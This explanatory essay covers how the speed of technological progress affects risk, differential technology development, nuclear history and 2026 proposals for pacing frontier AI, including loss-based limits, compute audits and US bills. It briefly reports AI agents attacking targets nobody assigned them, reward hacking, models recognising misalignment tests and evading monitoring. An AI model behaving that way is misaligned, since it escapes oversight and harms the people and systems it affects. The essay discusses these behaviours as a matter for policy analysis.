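At ζ = 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk, but at ζ = 2, going ten times as fast makes it ten times as large. A good safety policy can change this, because running more experiments at once gives society a reason to spend more on protection, and some protection covers all of them. For example, testing sewage for new viruses works just as well however many laboratories are handling viruses, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety cabinets.

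Faster progress can lower state risks while raising step risks, in which case an intermediate speed is safest. Suppose that at today's speed the state risks add up to about 10 percentage points and the step risks to 1, with ζ = 2. Speeding up then divides the state risks by the speedup factor and multiplies the step risks by the same factor. The total is 11 points at today's speed, about 6.3 at roughly three times that speed, and 11 again at ten times. Evidence that the world should speed up would therefore not be enough to show that it should speed up tenfold.

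Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* takes this view of the problem and finds that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can be finite, for the reason in the example. The finding that the safest rate is typically above zero is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, which few people propose. It is a much weaker argument against slowing one technology, because in the models all technologies speed up or slow down together.

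### Three claims about order

Whether slowing a technology is worthwhile depends partly on whether somebody will develop it anyway. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as research doesn't effectively stop. If it is true, funding decisions change when a capability arrives but not whether it does. Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false, because some technology might be physically possible but too difficult ever to develop, or people might never get round to it.

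If the conjecture is true, refusing to develop a weapon only delays it, but the delay can be useful if it leaves time to develop a defense. For example, a vaccine that is ready before a virus appears can save people whom a later vaccine can't. This is the reasoning behind differential technological development, a principle Bostrom first stated in 2002, which recommends slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that protect against them. If a protective technology can't come first, it should follow the dangerous one as soon as possible.

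Sandberg gives an ancient precedent in *Differential Technology Development*. The Mohists, a school of thinkers in China, spread knowledge of how to defend cities, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical. *Risk-sensitive innovation* extends the principle to substitutes, which remove a danger by making the dangerous technology unnecessary. Its example is low-emission energy, which gives people a reason to stop burning coal rather than protecting them from the smoke.

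Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis explains why the order could matter so much. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and international cooperation. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of over half the world's output for more than a decade.

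Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but among billions of people a few hundred would, and that would be enough. A black ball could also cause catastrophe when people act from ordinary motives. If global warming had been several times worse and fossil fuels even cheaper, billions of people could have ruined the climate while each did only slight damage.

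Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it and the completion conjecture are both true, people will eventually draw the black ball, and differential development can only buy time to prepare. That time is enough if a defence exists and people can finish it, but it doesn't help if destruction remains easier than defence however far technology advances. The only general answer Bostrom sees for those cases is extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He says little about the severe dangers of such powers, so his paper can't settle whether they would be worth having.

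### The bomb and the submarine

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could put inventions in a better order. Nobody knows in advance what research will lead to, most technologies can serve both attack and defence, and delay harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a cure. We can test each of these objections against the history of nuclear weapons, because it includes a dangerous technology and a later one that made it less dangerous.

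The United States built and used the atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. At first, each side had reason to fear a surprise attack that would destroy its weapons on the ground, so in a crisis each was strongly tempted to strike first. Submarine-launched missiles greatly reduced this temptation because no attacker could expect to find all the submarines. Nuclear strategists widely believe that by the mid-1960s both sides could reliably strike back after an attack, and that this made the standoff more stable. This protection came about 20 years after the bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 happened before it was in place.

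At least one physicist foresaw the danger 12 years before the first atomic bombs, though a more eminent one missed it. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The details were harder to predict. In 1954 American scientists expected a test bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

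The first objection is therefore only half right. People who want to change the order of inventions don't need to predict each one if they can tell that some lines of research are more dangerous than others. Bostrom's example is using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce and would at best make nuclear power slightly cheaper. But Szilard's foresight did not let him control the order. He persuaded some colleagues not to publish, then he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, whose government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could.

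The objection about attack and defence holds up better. A submarine that carries nuclear missiles is a weapon of mass destruction, and a funder who supported only "defensive" technology would have rejected it. Yet it was protective because it was hard to find, which changed the other side's incentives. Hardened missile silos are even more ambiguous. They protect a country's missiles from a surprise attack, but enough of them would let that country launch a surprise attack of its own. Anyone who wants to put protection first has to work out such effects case by case, because relying on a list of approved technologies would lead to mistakes.

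This protection also couldn't have come first, because the submarine couldn't carry the bomb until the bomb had been invented. Some protective technologies depend on knowledge of the dangerous ones. In such cases, differential development can at most shorten the gap between the two, and slowing the dangerous technology might slow the protective one too.

Delay by one side can be much more dangerous than delay by everybody. Many of the atomic bomb's builders thought delay would lead to far more deaths, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. If the United States had waited ten years while Germany carried on, Hitler might have had the only nuclear weapons in the world.

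The harm from delay is easier to estimate for civilian technology. The cure in the opening example would save 2.5 million lives if it came five years sooner, which is about 0.03% of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, holding it back for five years would be justified if that lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.03 percentage points. Few single drugs could pose that much risk, so there is no case for delaying the rest. A method that made it easy to design new epidemics might well pose more. Delaying all of medicine in order to delay that one method would lose vastly more lives than delaying the method alone, so the lives lost to delay count most heavily against slowing everything at once.

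### What automation changes

If nuclear history had run ten times as fast, the dangerous gap would have lasted two years instead of 20, leaving less time for a false alarm or a faulty switch to start a war. But the missile crisis would have lasted only 31 hours, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

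Whether faster progress makes the world safer depends on what causes crises. If they occur at some rate per year, a faster world has fewer of them. If new weapons and deployments cause them, it has just as many, with less time to resolve each one. Faster progress would therefore have prevented some accidents caused by faulty switches, but probably not the most dangerous crisis, which began when the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba.

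MacAskill and Moorhouse compare rapid technological change to a world in which technology advances at its usual pace but people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions with fixed schedules would have the most trouble keeping up. In 2020 the FDA's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would advance as much during those 15 days as it now does in 150. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't argue that faster progress would be worse overall. They expect AI advisers to help officials keep up, but an adviser can't shorten a legally required notice period, and people still need time to understand the advice before they act on it.

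Automation is also unlikely to help every defence equally, because some depend on slow physical work. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both work mostly on software. An AI that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for the defender too, and the defender can look first. But getting thousands of hospitals and water companies to install the repair is slow. If they could install repairs quickly, cybersecurity might resemble the last row of the earlier table, where safeguards speed up as much as inventions and the risk falls.

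Biology looks worse. AI can speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a vaccine then has to go through trials and reach billions of people. An attacker also has slow laboratory work to do, but on a smaller scale. New threats could therefore accumulate faster than the protection against them, as in the row where the risk rises to 40%. Such a backlog would least affect defences that cover many threats at once. For example, a sewage test that can detect unfamiliar viruses doesn't require someone to identify each one first, so a city can install it before any of them arrive.

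Faster growth could still allow societies to afford much more safety sooner, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect. But if weak links hold back incomes more than they hold back new weapons, the weapons will arrive before societies can afford that extra safety.

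## Ways to steer or slow automated research

People who want protection to arrive in time can try to steer research by changing what researchers work on, or to limit how fast frontier AI improves, which Amodei calls pacing. The main ideas for steering are older than automated research, and some have a track record. Most detailed plans for pacing date from the second half of 2026, so there is hardly any evidence about how they work.

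### Promising to buy the result

In an advance market commitment, donors promise to subsidise a product before it is on sale, which gives companies a reason to make it even if the people who need it are poor. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. According to *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), firms signed ten-year contracts to supply poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. A firm that promised 30 million of the projected 200 million doses needed each year secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million, as an extra payment on its early doses. Three vaccines followed, more than 150 million children received them, and Kremer and colleagues estimate that they saved about 700,000 lives.

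It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world almost five years faster than coverage for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, but that compares only two products. Suitable pneumococcal vaccines were already in late-stage trials by 2007, so the money mainly gave firms a reason to build enough capacity to make them. The case is good evidence that a commitment can get a nearly finished product to people, but only weak evidence that it can redirect early research.

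Automation should make these commitments cheaper. In the earlier example of a tropical treatment, health services could pay only $300 million. If the treatment cost $1 billion to develop, donors would have to add $700 million, but if AI cut the cost to $600 million, they would have to add only $300 million. Donors would still have to choose the product and guess a fair price. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, has argued that the pneumococcal subsidy overpaid two large companies.

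Prizes suit work whose results nobody can sell at a profit. In 2014 the organisers of the Longitude Prize offered £8 million for a quick test that would help doctors avoid needless antibiotics, and named a winner in 2024. A single large prize encourages the crowding that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe, because everyone except the winner gets nothing. AI agents would make entering cheaper and would aim for whatever the judges can score. A prize for a molecule that binds tightly to some protein might attract thousands of entries without producing a medicine.

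### Public computing power and data

A shortage of chips hurts researchers whose work helps poor people or has no buyers, and governments can give those researchers computing power. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of this kind, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2024. Free computing power makes up for a lack of money, but it doesn't change what scientists want, so a professor who cares about prestige could still use it on the same popular problems as everybody else. The programme could reserve it for neglected problems, but then officials would have to decide which problems count as neglected.

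Paying for data may work better, because Hao and colleagues found that data affected where scientists adopted AI far more than funding did. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that laboratories have been filling since 1971. If a government paid for similar data on crop pests in poor countries, anyone with a good model would have a reason to study those pests, and no official would have to choose between projects. But collecting the data would take years, and some biological data would also help people design viruses.

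### Funding protection first

Companies that develop a dangerous technology usually don't pay for the risk they create, and companies that develop a protective one can't charge everyone it protects. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose that governments and other funders correct this by considering technologies together. Before paying for a risky line of research, a funder would ask what could make it safer, defend against it or replace it, and would try to fund that first. For example, a funder worried about engineered viruses could pay for sewage monitoring now and postpone grants for research on making viruses more transmissible.

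This needs less foresight than picking a winning product, but more than funders usually have, as the missile submarine shows. Funders also control only part of research, and a company can pay for work that a public agency has postponed.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, trusts central authorities less. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argues for "d/acc", in which the d stands mainly for defensive and the acc for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software, preferably in forms that don't give a government or company more control over everyone else. He doesn't expect the profit motive alone to produce enough of these. In a January 2025 follow-up, he discusses paying projects after they have proved useful. Funders wouldn't have to predict what will work, but somebody would still have to cover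 the costs until the payment arrives. In case steering isn't enough, he also considers an emergency measure, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

AI companies can steer automated research faster than any funder, because they decide what their agents work on. OpenAI wants each generation of AI to help make the next one safer and easier to control, not just more capable. Anthropic goes a little further. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that makes future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety. The head start for safety work is also short, covering about 8% of the time if the model stays in use for six months.

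Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the improvements it could bring to pretraining. If he is right, directing AI labour to safety first will not be enough unless capabilities progress is also slowed.

### The call to pace the frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist. Critics asked why the companies didn't just stop. The usual answer is that they face a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Each company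 might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows alone falls behind and changes little.

On September 12, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies should already be slowing the growth of capabilities. His first reason was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could go after targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

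Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help them do this, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

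He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now argues that even an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. A useful test of any proposal to slow down is whether researchers would use the extra time to reduce the risk, because otherwise the delay only postpones the danger.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposed slowdown. But Musk expected research to continue at much the same speed while companies held back the results from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back results would protect people from misuse of new models but would not slow the feedback loop inside the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry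 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

### Rivals, self-interest and delayed cures

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six or seven months, but estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy. The article concludes that limiting American companies' computing power would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If Washington always wants a larger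 lead, the condition for slowing down will never be met.

A second objection is that the leading companies would benefit from the rules they propose. A limit on everyone's progress could keep the current leaders in front, and The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists regulatory capture among the criticisms of the July statement. But some of what Amodei wants is against his company's interests. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

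Anthropic's slowdown is harder to judge. In November, eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the actual one. The delay is probably real, because the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, when a false statement would have carried legal risk. But six weeks is short, and the company kept shipping products.

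Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This objection is strongest against slowing all research. Pacing limits the creation of more capable models, but biologists could keep using the existing ones, which they have barely begun to exploit. Pacing would still delay a cure if it depends on a model that companies have agreed not to train yet.

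### Limits based on prediction errors

An agreement to slow down needs a measure of speed that companies can't easily dispute. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a huge collection of text. Researchers then test it on text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

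loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

A model that correctly predicted every token with certainty would score 0. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, so, assuming natural logarithms, it typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or about 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at roughly 0.76, or 47%.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the model would give the right token a probability of about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He uses loss because a test of known dangers can't catch an ability that nobody has thought of, and because companies have tracked loss for years while other tests stopped being useful. He wants companies to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI well enough,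 for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

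The first is that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to score capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
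| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have done very little to slow the company during that period. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, which makes the limit more relevant now.

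The second drawback Kaplan raises is that companies could manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a company training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model's loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable the model was. An auditor would notice that, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual way of splitting text into tokens was cheating or good engineering.

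The third drawback is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. Kaplan also reports that Anthropic's larger models tend to do better in automated tests for misalignment, with scores from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). If a company replaced larger models with more heavily trained small ones, its models might therefore behave worse. This evidence is shaky, because the models are also getting better at recognising tests.

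Citing Kaplan's article, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a limit would also leave companies free to keep discovering better training methods. The unused discoveries would accumulate, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues share this worry but still support a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. They think the accumulated discoveries make matters worse only if the later rush does more harm than the extra time did good.

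Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, figures on how much AI speeds up research, and resident auditors. He would also have companies wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. This combination is harder to cheat than any single number, but it is also harder to turn into a rule, because the measures will sometimes conflict and someone has to decide which one takes priority.

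### Publishing how fast research is going

Disclosure rules could help companies trust each other's promises by letting them see what their rivals are doing, though the rules wouldn't slow anyone directly. Anthropic has proposed that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well they supervise their agents and how they divide their computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development but took part in more than 90% of it. A company could therefore look slightly or almost completely automated, depending on whether it counted only the work AI led or all the work AI took part in.

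Outside verification would help if the outsiders can publish what they find. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled was published with most of the best evidence removed, and thezvi thinks the companies' newer promises of employee-like access have also fallen short, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes audited accounts of how companies use computing power. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each one by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. It would then move computing power away from capability research. In the paper's example, capability research falls from 64% of the total to 19%, service to customers rises from 19% to 51%, and other research rises from 4% to 11%.

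They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A rough check gives a similar answer. Going from 64% to 15% would divide the computing power for capability research by 4.3. That computing power has been growing about threefold a year, so the cut would undo about 16 months of growth. The cap would not affect staff or algorithms, so the real delay should be somewhat shorter.

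This proposal steers automated research as well as slowing it. It costs companies less than leaving the chips idle, because customers, some of whom develop drugs, pay for the computing power they use. But a company could move the chips back within days of deciding to leave the agreement, or hide some of them from the auditor.

### What Congress is considering

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on frontier AI before the US Congress in early December. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but only one deals directly with the pace of progress.

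- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would let the government require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.
- The MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
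- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes the July version, which would have made companies publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review.

The SAFE AI Act would leave officials to choose the speed limit and how to measure it. They would face the problems Kaplan describes with less information than he has. They might set a limit too loose to change anything, or one that stopped harmless work. A company that helped them choose the measure could steer them towards one on which it did well. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the bill as a minimum that states may exceed, which would give some protection against a weak federal rule.

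In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls for legislation that sets speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Tech Trenches, he wants a required wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's voluntary 14 days.

The November elections improved the chances of a law but didn't make one likely. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes there, and overriding a veto from a president who has rejected a slowdown would take two-thirds of each chamber. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

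### Mild or self-sustaining acceleration

Whether steering or slowing works better depends on how strong the feedback loop in AI research is. At the strength estimated earlier, 0.56, progress settles at about 2.3 times the pace it would have without the loop. If a rule on how companies use AI in their own research weakened the loop by a quarter, to 0.42, progress would settle at 1.7 times that pace, a useful but modest reduction. If the loop's strength is 1.1, progress keeps accelerating without the rule. With the rule, the strength would fall to about 0.83, and progress would settle at just under six times the pace without the loop.

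If acceleration is mild, the case for steering is stronger than the case for slowing. Deliveries of the pneumococcal vaccines began about three years after the pledge. At twice the old pace, technology would make six years' worth of progress in that time, which a donor can plan for. Slowing would reduce the risk less than in the runaway case and would still delay whatever the better models would have made possible.

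Most steering is too slow for a self-sustaining acceleration. If progress starts at the old pace and doubles in speed every year, the first three years bring seven years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the next three bring 56. No committee could sensibly choose which vaccines or prizes to fund that far ahead. Directing AI labour to safety research is the exception, because that research would speed up along with the AI, at least where a computer can check the results.

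Some ways of slowing research would also fail in that case. If the pace doubles every year, halving it once gains only one year, which is why Larsen and Dean want to use their year to negotiate something more durable. A waiting period is more promising because it sets a minimum time for each turn of the loop, and Ord showed that a minimum time rules out infinite growth. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, companies could use at most four to six new generations a year to build their successors. But if each generation were twice as capable as the last, six generations would multiply capability 64-fold, so the waiting period would have to be combined with a limit on the size of each step.

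Nobody yet knows which case applies, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve put the strength of the loop both above and below 1. Donors can wait for better evidence before deciding what to fund, but lawmakers have less time. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in early 2027, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later, in the second half of 2028. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.
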